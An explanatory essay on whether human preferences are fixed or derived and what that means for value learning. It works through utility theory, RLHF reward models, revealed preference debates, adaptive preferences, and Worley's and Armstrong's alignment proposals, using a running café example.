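# Are preferences fixed objects or derived quantities? The question in value learning

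## Preferences, rewards and the question of what is being learned

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour, statements or judgements. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Researchers work on it because it is very hard to write down in advance everything a system should aim at. In most methods, they collect people's choices, assume some rule connecting those choices to what the people want, and fit a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. The AI system then aims for outcomes with high numbers.

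Value learning is simplest if the person already has a preference that stays the same while the system learns, and that an observer can tell apart from the person's beliefs and mistakes. On a rival view, preferences are products of something else, such as reasons, habits, bodily needs or, in one proposal, the reduction of uncertainty. If that is right, a fitted function may describe the person's preferences when they are measured but miss whatever produces them.

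### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts preferences with judgements about a single thing ("this coffee is good") and with impersonal comparisons ("this café is better than that one").

Ana buys a coffee every morning, usually at café A. On Monday she tries a new café, B, and on Tuesday she returns to A. Her preference relation consists of all her comparisons between options in a given set, such as A, B and no coffee. Theorists usually require this relation to be complete, meaning that for any two options Ana prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that if she ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z.

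If Ana's preferences over a finite menu meet both conditions, they can be represented by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when she prefers X to Y. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to no coffee. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 100, 7 and −4, since only the order matters. Economists use gambles to give meaning to the gaps between the numbers. If Ana is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and no coffee, then B's utility is halfway between the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

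Real choices are less orderly. The simplest way to infer preferences from behaviour is to count X as at least as good as Y if the person ever chooses X when Y is available. By that rule, Ana's choices on Monday and Tuesday make the two cafés equally good, even if she then chooses A a hundred more times.

So researchers in machine learning usually let choice be noisy. Under the softmax choice rule, which also goes by the names Boltzmann rationality and multinomial logit, a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

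P(A) = exp(β·u(A)) / [exp(β·u(A)) + exp(β·u(B))]

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 Ana picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the better café approaches 1. Her odds of picking A over B are exp(β·[u(A) − u(B)]). If she picks A three times in four over several months, her odds are 3 to 1, so with β set to 1 the utility difference is ln 3, or about 1.10.

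That figure is partly a convention, because Ana's choices fix only the product of β and the utility difference. With β = 2, the difference would be 0.55. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, sets the scale to 1 for this reason but warns that a parameter may exist even if the data cannot identify it. More seriously, the rule makes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options independent of what other options are available. If B opened an identical second branch next door, the rule predicts that Ana's odds would become 3 to 1 to 1 and her share of visits to A would drop from 75% to 60%, even though she would have no new reason to leave A.

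### Rewards, and learning them from behaviour

Ana's mornings form a series, and one visit may affect the next. The standard formal model of such a series is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, the probability that each action in a state leads to each possible next state, and a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of rewards over time, often with rewards discounted by a constant factor for each step of delay.

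A sum of this kind cannot express every preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it requires each state to contain all the history that matters, and that without careful design it poorly represents a wish such as keeping a promise. For example, a reward function can capture Ana's wish not to visit the same café four days running if the state includes her last three visits, but not if it records only that it is morning.

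The terms "reward" and "value" are also ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several things that researchers mean by "reward": the intrinsic desirability of a state, a biological signal that promotes learning, an instrumental value that helps in training, and a way of marking out a goal. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward, but in "value learning" it usually means something that people care about or believe to be right.

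Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A researcher records Ana's visits and assumes that she approximately maximises some reward function R. The researcher then calculates how probable her visits would be under each candidate R, commonly using a version of the softmax rule, and favours the candidates that make them most probable. Many quite different candidates can fit equally well, and there are theorems about this problem.

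Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies a related idea to language models. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. They then train the original model to write answers that score well.

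Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way of fitting the scores, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a latent strength p, and a judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability p(i) / [p(i) + p(j)]. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into the softmax rule for two options with β = 1. The probability then depends only on r(i) − r(j), so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. When the gap between two answers is zero, the loss on each comparison is ln 2, about 0.69. If judges pick the first answer three times in four, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.56, when the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, the same figure as in Ana's case.

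In RLHF, though, the choices usually come from many people. If three judges always pick the first answer and one always picks the second, the reward gap is 1.10, the same as for a single judge who, like Ana, picks the first answer three times out of four. But the gap from the pooled choices doesn't measure how strongly any one judge prefers an answer.

### What the 1.10 might describe

Even for Ana alone, several explanations fit. Perhaps she likes A better but makes a mistake one morning in four. Or perhaps she always goes where she would rather be, but her liking for each café varies with the weather, the queue and her mood, none of which the observer sees. The softmax formula is consistent with both. Train (2010), in *Logit*, traces the formula to Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities, and to Jacob Marschak, who showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms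 are consistent with utility maximisation. If the unobserved part of each option's utility follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, a person who always maximises utility will look exactly like a softmax chooser. The *Conclusion* of a Stanford textbook on modelling human preferences cautions that this step builds in assumptions about human cognition that may not hold.

Ana may also be repeating the sequence A, A, A, B because she likes a change, in which case her choices contain no noise. Or she may sometimes go to B to find out what it is like.

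All these explanations yield the same proportion and therefore the same number, but they imply different behavior once circumstances change. More time to think should make slips rarer but leave the effects of weather unchanged. A full description of B's menu should end exploratory visits but not affect a taste for variety. Someone who only wants to forecast next month's coffee sales can ignore these differences, but a system meant to act on Ana's behalf in situations she has not yet met has to account for them.

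### "Fixed", "bounded" and "derived"

To treat Ana's preference as a fixed object is to make three claims at once, and they can fail separately.

A preference is fixed, in the sense the debate needs, if it exists before anyone measures it and remains stable over time. If someone asks Ana on the Sunday before café B opens which café she prefers, she may well answer, but she could be making up her answer from the sign in the window and a general fondness for new places. Even a preference that exists before the question can be gone a week later. It can change because somebody asked, because the setting changed, or because an app kept recommending B. A stable answer also doesn't require a preexisting preference, since Ana might have nothing stored and still construct the same answer every time because the same considerations always come to mind.

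The remaining claim is that the preference is bounded, meaning that an observer can separate it from Ana's beliefs, perception and planning. If she goes to A because she wrongly thinks B has no seats, her choice reflects that belief, and a good learner should not infer that she dislikes B. Decision theory separates preferences from beliefs by assigning utilities to complete outcomes and using beliefs to determine how likely each outcome is. New information can then change which café Ana prefers without changing how she values the outcomes. Whether a human mind contains any such division is an empirical question. Ana's preference might be steady but not bounded if her expectations of a café partly determine how its coffee tastes to her.

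"Derived" is also ambiguous. In its causal sense, some other process produces the preference. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' causal model, a person first evaluates the options under separate concepts (Ana might rate the cafés for taste, quiet and price), then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as they allow, and only then decides. The proposal about uncertainty is also causal but involves a different process. In a statistical sense, the 1.10 is derived because somebody calculated it from a record of visits, which is true whatever theory of Ana's mind is correct. People also call a preference derived when a deeper preference explains it, as when Ana prefers A because she prefers quiet and believes that A is quieter. Philosophers call such preferences extrinsic. The dispute over value learning is mainly about the causal sense, which is what "derived" means in this report unless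 otherwise qualified.

A derived preference can still be stable. If Ana's preference for A comes from her love of quiet and her belief about A, it will last as long as those two last, which may be decades. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker built a research programme on this possibility. They argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing reflect changes in prices and incomes, or more broadly in information, while well-behaved underlying preferences remain stable. The formal work surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some reason to doubt that such explanations cover every case, but the position is coherent, and it combines derivation with stability. Evidence that preferences have causes is therefore not by itself evidence against value learning.

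Derivation does affect how a preference carries over to new conditions. If A installs loudspeakers, someone who knows only the 1.10 has no basis for predicting Ana's response, but someone who knows that she goes there for the quiet will expect her to leave.

### What alignment researchers assume

How much of this matters to current practice depends on what researchers think they are learning, which most do not specify. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) audits 94 papers on value alignment. The team started with four highly cited papers on training AI systems to follow human preferences and instructions, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those centrally concerned with values. Two team members then scored each paper against a list of questions. The table gives the main results and the rate of annotator agreement on each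 question.

| What the papers do | Share of papers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Treat values as static | 53% | 51% |

The bottom row bears most directly on fixed preferences and is the weakest result. Agreement of 51% is barely better than chance here, and the 53% combines papers that treat values as static with papers that only leave their change unexplained, because the scoring rules count both the same way. The result on preferences standing in for values is much firmer, although the sample leans towards RLHF because of the papers it grew from. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising, since utility maximisation is an inherent part of RLHF. IEAI (2026), a research brief from the Technical University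 of Munich, similarly judges that most AI deployed at scale rests on the assumption that matching people's preferences means matching their values, but it relies on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for this claim rather than on a count of its own.

Smart and colleagues also argue that anyone who aligns models by optimising preferences is committed to a theory that values are individual, static and a matter of maximising a utility function. That seems too strong, because an engineer can use a Bradley-Terry score to summarise what judges chose without holding any view about what goes on in their minds. Lambert similarly says that, in practice, people who use RLHF try to improve a model's performance on specific skills and do not measure how well it matches specific values.

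On the modest reading, the scores summarise the judges' comparisons. Such a summary is reliable for conditions like those in which the data was collected, but RLHF does not stay within them. Judges' preferences can shift as they label successive examples, while the fitting procedure treats the examples as independent, a mismatch that Lambert also notes. Training then pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any that the judges compared. An engineer who expects the scores to remain accurate for those answers is assuming that something in the judges stays the same when the answers change.

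## What economists and philosophers take a preference to be

Economists have long disagreed about whether predicting someone's choices requires anything inside that person to stay the same. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states, mainly because economists then thought that nobody could measure utility. His proposal grew into revealed preference theory.

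### A test of consistency

The theory rests on the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a person chooses X when Y is available, she must never choose Y over X from another menu that contains both. For purchases, an option is "available" if the buyer can afford it.

Suppose Ana spends exactly €10 a week on coffees and buns. In week 1 a coffee costs €1 and a bun €2, and in week 2 the prices swap. The table gives two possible histories, which differ only in what she buys in week 1.

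| | Week 1 basket | Week 2 basket | Week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 8 coffees, 1 bun | 4 coffees, 2 buns | €8 | €17 |
| Fails | 2 coffees, 4 buns | 4 coffees, 2 buns | €8 | €8 |

In the history that passes, Ana buys 8 coffees and 1 bun in week 1, when 4 coffees and 2 buns would have left her with €2 to spare, so her purchase reveals a preference for the first basket. She switches to the second basket in week 2, but by then the first costs €17, more than she can afford. In the history that fails, she can afford both baskets in both weeks and picks a different one each time. Indifference can't explain these choices, because each week the basket she rejected would have left her €2 for something extra.

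With more goods and more weeks, contradictions can also take the form of longer loops, where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from any finite record of prices and purchases that contains no such loop. One such function for Ana's consistent history is c⁴·b, where c is the number of coffees and b the number of buns. Anyone who maximises it spends four fifths of their budget on coffee at any prices, which matches the €8 of her €10 that Ana spends on coffee in both weeks.

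But Ana may never have compared two baskets. She may just follow a rule of spending €8 on coffee and the rest on buns, and her purchases would fit the function perfectly for as long as she kept to the rule. Afriat's theorem shows that a consistent buyer acts as if she were maximising something, but it does not show how she decides what to buy. Nor does failing the test show that she has no preferences. She might have bought the extra buns in week 1 for a visiting nephew, or come to like coffee more by week 2. The test assumes one ranking for the whole period, so it cannot distinguish a change of taste from inconsistent preferences. It can also be very easy to pass. If prices stay the same and Ana's budget doubles, she will pass however she divides the money, as long as she spends all of it.

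Economists now use these results mostly as a tool. They fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices from other menus, as Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Philosophers debate the stronger thesis that a preference in economics is nothing more than a pattern in choices.

### What counts as the same option

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a dinner guest who can take an apple or nothing, and takes nothing because the apple is the last piece of fruit in the basket. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Adding a third option reverses her choice between the apple and nothing, which breaks the axiom, but she is only being polite.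 In another case, a visitor happily stays for tea but goes home when the host offers tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the host from the added option.

Treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options solves the problem. But if options are redescribed for every menu, no option ever appears on two menus, and no choice can violate the axiom. Revealed preference theory therefore needs a rule for when to redescribe an option.

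The theory also has to account for beliefs. If Ana avoids café B only because she wrongly thinks it has no seats, her choice alone is misleading evidence of what she prefers. Beck lists this problem as one of the two most common objections to the theory.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma's careful defence, *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), accepts that economists must consider the chooser's mental states, but only to find out what she thinks her options are. Thoma proposes that the description of an option should fit the person's beliefs about it and include a feature whenever believing it present rather than absent would change her choice. An apple's description should therefore mention that it is the last piece of fruit if that affects whether she takes it, but not the colour of the basket if that makes no difference to her. A preference can then still be a pattern in choices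 among options described this way.

Beck replies that the features which change a person's choices are exactly the ones she cares about, so the rule reintroduces her motives under another name. This seems to me only half right. A researcher could in principle find the relevant features by varying what people believe and watching what they do, without any theory of why those features matter to them. But the researcher would need to know what they believe, and a list of choices doesn't include that. On Thoma's defence, then, preference is still behavioural, but it can't be inferred from choices alone.

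### Preferences as states of mind

Mentalists hold that preferences are real states of mind that help to cause choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defends this view against behaviourism, which takes preferences and beliefs to be mere redescriptions of behaviour. Its main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 that theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List answer that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. Two theories that agree on every choice may also differ in what they predict about people's statements or bodily responses, so researchers could use such evidence to distinguish them. And if the best theory of behaviour requires some unobserved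 state, Dietrich and List think we should believe in that state for the same reason that we believe in electrons.

The argument is a good one against Gul and Pesendorfer, but it offers value learning limited support, because mentalism treats preferences as real only to the extent that psychology needs them. Dietrich and List also insist that the best theory of behaviour need not involve maximising anything. They mention Herbert Simon's satisficing, in which a person settles for an option that is good enough. If a theory of that kind turned out to be the best, we would have reason to believe in thresholds and search rules, but perhaps no reason to believe in a ranking of all the options.

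The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes a preference, as economists use the word, to be a total subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking that takes into account everything the person finds relevant to the choice. In everyday speech, Ana can say that she would prefer to stay at home but is going out because she promised. On Hausman's definition, if the promise leads her to rank going out above staying at home, she prefers to go out.

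How people rank actions usually depends on their beliefs and their preferences among consequences, as in decision theory. Many of those consequences are things no one ever gets to choose. For example, people can prefer one lottery prize to another, though they cannot choose which they win. Hausman treats a complete and consistent ranking as an idealisation that works tolerably well when the options are few and the setting is familiar.

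In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma also replies to mentalists with the example of a woman who drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist must rank very specific options, such as coffee on a day without a meeting. Thoma doubts that people have such detailed attitudes, since on Monday the woman just wanted coffee.

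According to Beck, a preference can be whatever mechanism, conscious or not, makes a person choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. He then imagines an economist who sees this person only on quiet days and fits a function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function summarizes the observed choices perfectly but is false as a description of the mechanism, because the person would choose tea before a meeting.

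Behaviourists can ask what is gained by saying that someone chose coffee because she preferred it. Their critics object that if a preference is just the pattern of her choices, it cannot explain them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation need not name a cause and can work by showing that many choices fit one pattern. That may be enough for forecasts in familiar markets, but not for predicting what people will choose when the pattern no longer holds.

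### Stable tastes behind changing demand

Preferences can be treated as fixed if they are taken to be the tastes underlying behaviour, rather than the behaviour itself. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) treat these tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person, likening them to the Rocky Mountains. They then have to explain how purchases can change so much when tastes do not.

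Stigler and Becker begin by treating market goods as means to the things households want, such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music. They call these things commodities, and households produce them from purchases, time and skill. Utility depends only on the commodities. Each commodity has a "shadow price", which is the value of the purchases and time needed to produce one more unit.

Stigler and Becker's leading case is the old observation that the more good music people hear, the more they want. In their model, a person produces music appreciation from listening time and musical skill. Past appreciation builds skill, and skill makes each hour of listening yield more appreciation. The cost of one more unit of appreciation is the value of an hour divided by the appreciation an extra hour yields, minus the value of the future listening time that the added skill saves.

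If we leave out that last term and value an hour at €20, a novice who gets one unit of appreciation from an hour pays €20 per unit. Years later, the same person gets two units from an hour and pays €10 per unit. Appreciation has become cheaper, so the listener consumes more of it, with the same tastes as before. Whether the listener also spends more hours on music depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the price elasticity is 1.5, halving the price multiplies appreciation by about 2.8 and hours by about 1.4. If it is 0.5, appreciation still rises by about 40%, but hours fall by about 30%.

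With heroin, by contrast, past use lowers the capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria costs more to produce. If demand for euphoria is inelastic enough, the user takes more heroin over time but gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way. It makes people believe, correctly or not, that a product yields more of some commodity, which lowers the commodity's shadow price without changing their tastes.

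A writer in Mises Daily, published by a free-market advocacy institute, complains that this rules out changes of taste by definition, since nobody ever observes the constant tastes. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be directly proved and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They do draw predictions from it. For example, a tax on a harmfully addictive good should do little to reduce addicts' use, and the young should adapt more than the old to a permanent change in the environment, because they have more years to benefit from new skills. But someone who thinks young people have more malleable tastes would also predict that the young adapt more.

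A deeper difficulty is that the music model can also be read as describing a change in taste. Stigler and Becker note that it can be restated so that an hour of music becomes more valuable to the listener as skill grows. In that version, the person's ranking of an hour of music against an hour of something else changes. The equations are identical, and the two versions differ only in whether "taste" refers to appreciation or to listening. So the charge that the theory can't be proved wrong applies to the general thesis, which can always attribute a change to some unseen skill or price, but not to a particular model that measures skill separately, say by years of lessons.

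For value learning, the music case shows that fixed preferences may concern something the data don't directly record. An observer can count hours of listening and concert tickets, but appreciation has no market price or units.

### Which properties move the chooser

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, model preferences as derived from a fixed weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. At any given moment, a person considers only some properties of the options, and these make up the person's motivational state. The person prefers X to Y if X's combination of these properties ranks above Y's.

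One of their examples is about cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Suppose Ana's weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then no relevant property. She is choosing between a plain oatcake, which is healthy but not sweet, and an éclair, which is sweet but not healthy.

| What is salient to Ana | What counts for the oatcake | What counts for the éclair | She prefers |
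|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness only | nothing | sweet | éclair |
| Health only | healthy | nothing | oatcake |
| Both | healthy | sweet | oatcake |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | neither; she is indifferent |

If Ana walks past the bakery window thinking only about sweetness, she prefers the éclair. When a friend mentions cholesterol, health also becomes salient and her preference reverses. Her weighing relation has not changed, and she need not have learnt anything new about either cake.

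Dietrich and List prove that a person's changing preferences fit this pattern if she is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties, and if making a new property salient does not change her preference between two options that both lack it. (The proof also requires that whenever two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing just the properties they share.) They argue that changes in information alone could not explain such preference changes. A man fighting alcoholism may avoid a bar because he knows he would want wine once inside, even though he has nothing to learn about wine. Information also tends to accumulate, while preferences of this kind can switch back and forth repeatedly.

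With enough properties and no independent way to tell which are salient, a modeller could make this model fit anything Ana does too, by giving each situation its own set of salient properties. Dietrich and List answer that even one modest assumption gives the model content. If at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into at most eight levels, because three yes-or-no properties make only eight combinations. This constraint is weak, but the model becomes informative when psychologists can predict which settings make which properties salient.

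The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a person making up her mind assigns weights to her reasons rather than discovering weights that already exist. If he is right about hard choices, there are no stable weights to learn before the person decides.

Even if the weighing relation is stable, it is not obvious that it should be called a preference. Dietrich and List offer a second reading of their model, in which the relation is a fixed preference over options as the person perceives them. Someone who sees a latte and a flat white as the same drink is indifferent between them, and may start to prefer one after learning to tell them apart. On this reading, preferences are fixed only because such changes are attributed to how the person perceives the options.

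There is reason to doubt that preferences are bounded. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of what a person values lies in how she divides up her options. In her example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now a convinced atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different lunch than asking "spicy or not?" Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values something of her old life. This may be only a habit of thought, but an observer who had to pick the options before inferring a reward function would still have to choose between Masha's categories and a neutral set, and that choice would affect which values were inferred.

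### Whether the origin of a preference matters

Even if an observer correctly works out what Ana prefers, whether anyone should give it to her may depend on how she came to prefer it. Followers of David Hume deny this, because they think a preference is open to criticism only if it conflicts with other preferences or rests on a false belief.

The best-known objection to theories that equate welfare with getting what one wants concerns adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can get. In 1982 the social theorist Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. On such a theory, fencing off the grapes for good does the fox no harm. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because it couldn't have them, so its lack of interest cannot show that the fence is harmless. He distinguished this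 adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

Sen made a similar point about poverty. People deprived for a long time often learn to want little and complain little. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, from the year after the Bengal famine began. Far fewer widows than widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were a notably deprived group. Martha Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less than the men earned and saw nothing to protest about. Nussbaum concluded that governments should judge people's lives against a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whatever people have come to want.

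Critics worry about who writes the list. They also point out that a woman who accepts a bad bargain may know that it is bad and that the alternatives are worse. Adaptation is not always a loss, either. Everyone's preferences adapt to something, and Elizabeth Barnes has argued that if we dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation, we assume what we should be trying to find out.

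I think the critics are right that a preference's origin alone settles very little. What the person would want without the constraint matters more. If Jayamma would take equal pay as soon as someone offered it, her silence was a poor guide to her preferences. This test has limits, because some people keep refusing long after the constraint is gone.

Learning where a preference came from can also lead a person to give it up. Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who makes himself love useless accessories in order to sell them. When he loses his job and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras, he remembers how he came to want them and doesn't act on the desire. A preference that people keep after learning its origin seems to have a better claim to satisfaction than one they give up, though someone raised to be obedient may know where her obedience came from and still keep it.

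L. A. Paul raised a different problem in 2014 about choices that change the person who makes them. Someone deciding whether to have a child cannot know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. If she goes by her present preferences, she may be ignoring those of her future self, but her future preferences depend on which option she chooses. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

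One reply is that she can treat this as ordinary uncertainty and look at how things turned out for people like her. Paul answers that she would then be basing one of the most personal decisions of her life on statistics about strangers.

In a 2019 book, Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. In a simple case with two selves, Ana's present self scores having a child at 3 and remaining childless at 6. Her later self will score having a child at 10 if she has one, and being childless at 6 if she doesn't. If her present self gets weight w and her later self gets 1 − w, having a child scores 3w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 7w, and remaining childless scores 6. She should therefore have the child if w is below 4/7, or about 57%.

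Combining scores from different selves requires a common scale, which is as hard to justify as comparing the satisfactions of two different people. It also gives a higher score to any change that makes the later self easier to please, as when the fox stops wanting grapes.

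## The proposal that preferences come from reducing uncertainty

Stigler and Becker traced changing choices to stable tastes, and Dietrich and List traced them to a stable way of weighing properties. Both explanations start from something that already ranks outcomes. G. Gordon Worley, who writes on AI alignment and also publishes as Gordon Seidoh Worley, proposed starting from a more basic process in perception that doesn't yet rank anything a person could choose. He proposed this in a comment on a post by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong.

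### Alice's poker hand

*Figuring out what Alice wants* (Armstrong, 2018) describes a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may love Bob and expect to lose to him. Armstrong argues that her other behaviour helps observers decide between these explanations only because they already assume a great deal about how people work. That behaviour includes how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her friends, and what she does after glimpsing his cards. An agent that wants love could act, in every situation, exactly like one that wants money. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had already proved a general version of this result.

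People's assumptions about one another are quite similar, though. For example, they mostly agree on who is angry and that drink impairs judgement. Armstrong therefore hoped to extract these shared assumptions and build them into the AI. A commenter objected that extracting them is no easier than extracting the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed, but thought both were possible.

Pressed for a definition, he said that people build partial models of real or imagined situations and label some outcomes in them as better or worse. He called a model with its label a proto-preference. As he had sketched in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, two algorithms can produce the same actions while labelling different outcomes as better, so someone who looked inside could tell the algorithms apart. The critic replied that if Alice imagines what Bob wants, her head also contains Bob's labels, and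 a researcher must still decide which labels are hers.

### From perception to preference

Worley's comment gives a different account of what underlies preferences. People use the idea of a preference to explain why someone does this and not that. But before Ana can choose, her perception must have divided the world into options. When she sees a colour, for example, her visual system has already reduced the light to far fewer distinctions than a full description would contain. Worley counts this reduction as the first choice, although it doesn't feel like one because it happens outside conscious control.

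He suggests that these early choices tend to minimise uncertainty, which he considers the simplest principle that covers the cases. Reducing uncertainty in the long run can, he adds, mean accepting more of it for a while, as when Ana tries a new café to find out what it is like. The system then produces a signal of how well it has done, which is positive if the remaining uncertainty is below some threshold, negative if it is above, and neutral if it is too close to the threshold to tell. More complex preferences develop from these signals over further levels. Because the brain also perceives its own activity, the same process applies to thoughts. Ana's preference for café A would develop late in this process, from many signals that were not about coffee.

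Worley thought that this removed many of the confusions that come from treating a preference, or even a proto-preference, as a definite thing, though he didn't go through them one by one. On his account, there may be no sharp answer to which labels in Alice's head are hers, because the labels are only convenient descriptions of a process. But the comment contains no experiment or formal model, and Worley only sketches how simple signals could lead to a preference for one career over another.

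### From uncertainty to prediction error

Worley developed the idea in *Minimization of prediction error as a foundation for human values in AI alignment*, a post on GreaterWrong (2019), which mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong. He models the brain as a hierarchy of control systems. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set point and acts to shrink the difference. Each of Worley's systems likewise compares its input, from the senses or from other systems, with the input it predicts. A small error produces a positive signal and a large one a negative signal. These signals travel up the hierarchy, and people call them "good" and "bad".

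Prediction error differs from uncertainty. If Ana is sure that café A is open and finds it shut, her uncertainty was low but her prediction error is large. Worley treats the two ideas as continuous, and the later version is more definite.

Worley uses the proposal to explain several common experiences. Familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict, and people feel loss when those things change. Someone whose behaviour is hard to predict seems creepy. Mixed feelings arise when some systems in a hierarchy produce small errors and others produce large ones. Worley warns that such explanations can become just-so stories, which fit whatever has already happened.

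The post also argues against inferring values from behaviour. An observer doing this treats a person's true values as a hidden variable and has to rely heavily on assumptions to infer them. Worley thinks the resulting errors would be dangerous in a very capable AI system because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it hard. If his theory were entirely right, researchers could read the relevant signals from neurons, and the only errors would come from measurement. The theory would also apply to irrational people without changes.

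This criticism only partly applies to Armstrong, its main target. He had already said that he needed a non-behavioural definition of preference, and his proto-preferences are inside the head. Measuring neurons also wouldn't remove the need for assumptions, because someone would still have to decide which signals count as the person's values.

### Preferences that come after decisions

In a later post, Worley instead argues that people make decisions through some process in the brain, and that their preferences are the statistical regularities in those decisions. Ana's preference for café A, for example, is the pattern of going there three mornings in four. Her meta-preferences, or preferences about her own preferences, are regularities among such regularities. Worley points out that animals make decisions whether or not they know what they prefer. He allows that preferences can also have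 some influence on decisions, since Ana may notice that she usually goes to A and let that guide her.

Worley grants that this resembles revealed preference theory. But he wants an AI system to align with the process that generates decisions, because he thinks only that process captures everything people value. The disagreement is partly about the word "preference", which Beck uses for the mechanism behind choices. Worley says he could be persuaded to use it that way too.

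A commenter questioned what "after" means here. A computer plays a video game because electric charge moves, but the charge doesn't move before the game happens. They are the same events described at two levels. Worley largely agreed, so his claim is that preferences reduce to something more basic, which doesn't require them to come later in time.

In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley (2020) calls the inputs to the decision process "values". His best guess is that they consist of valence, the positive or negative quality of an experience, in which case identifying them would be a task for neuroscience. Rohin Shah, who ran the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that alignment requires working out what values are. He would expect good results from an AI system that was like his friends but far more intelligent, even though they are as confused about human values as he is. He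 also found it much easier to model humans than to model evolution, which produced them. Worley conceded that a generating process is harder to model than what it generates, but he defended the work as insurance because he expected the easier methods to fail.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

Armstrong tried instead to build a utility function from partial preferences, which are simple comparisons that each belong to the mental model the person was using at the time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis, and the AI system does most of the inference. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes how the system sorts the comparisons by level, with preferences about preferences at the top. It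 then works downwards, updating its method after each level, and ends with a utility function over whole histories of the world.

Suppose Ana ranks an éclair above an oatcake with a weight of 3 when she passes the bakery, but ranks the oatcake above the éclair with a weight of 2 at the doctor's. If the system compares only these weights, it favors the éclair. But Ana also wishes she cared less about sweet things. If the system applies that wish first and halves the weight of the bakery comparison to 1.5, it favors the oatcake. Armstrong would still keep the éclair preference at a low weight, because he fears where a habit of discarding preferences might lead.

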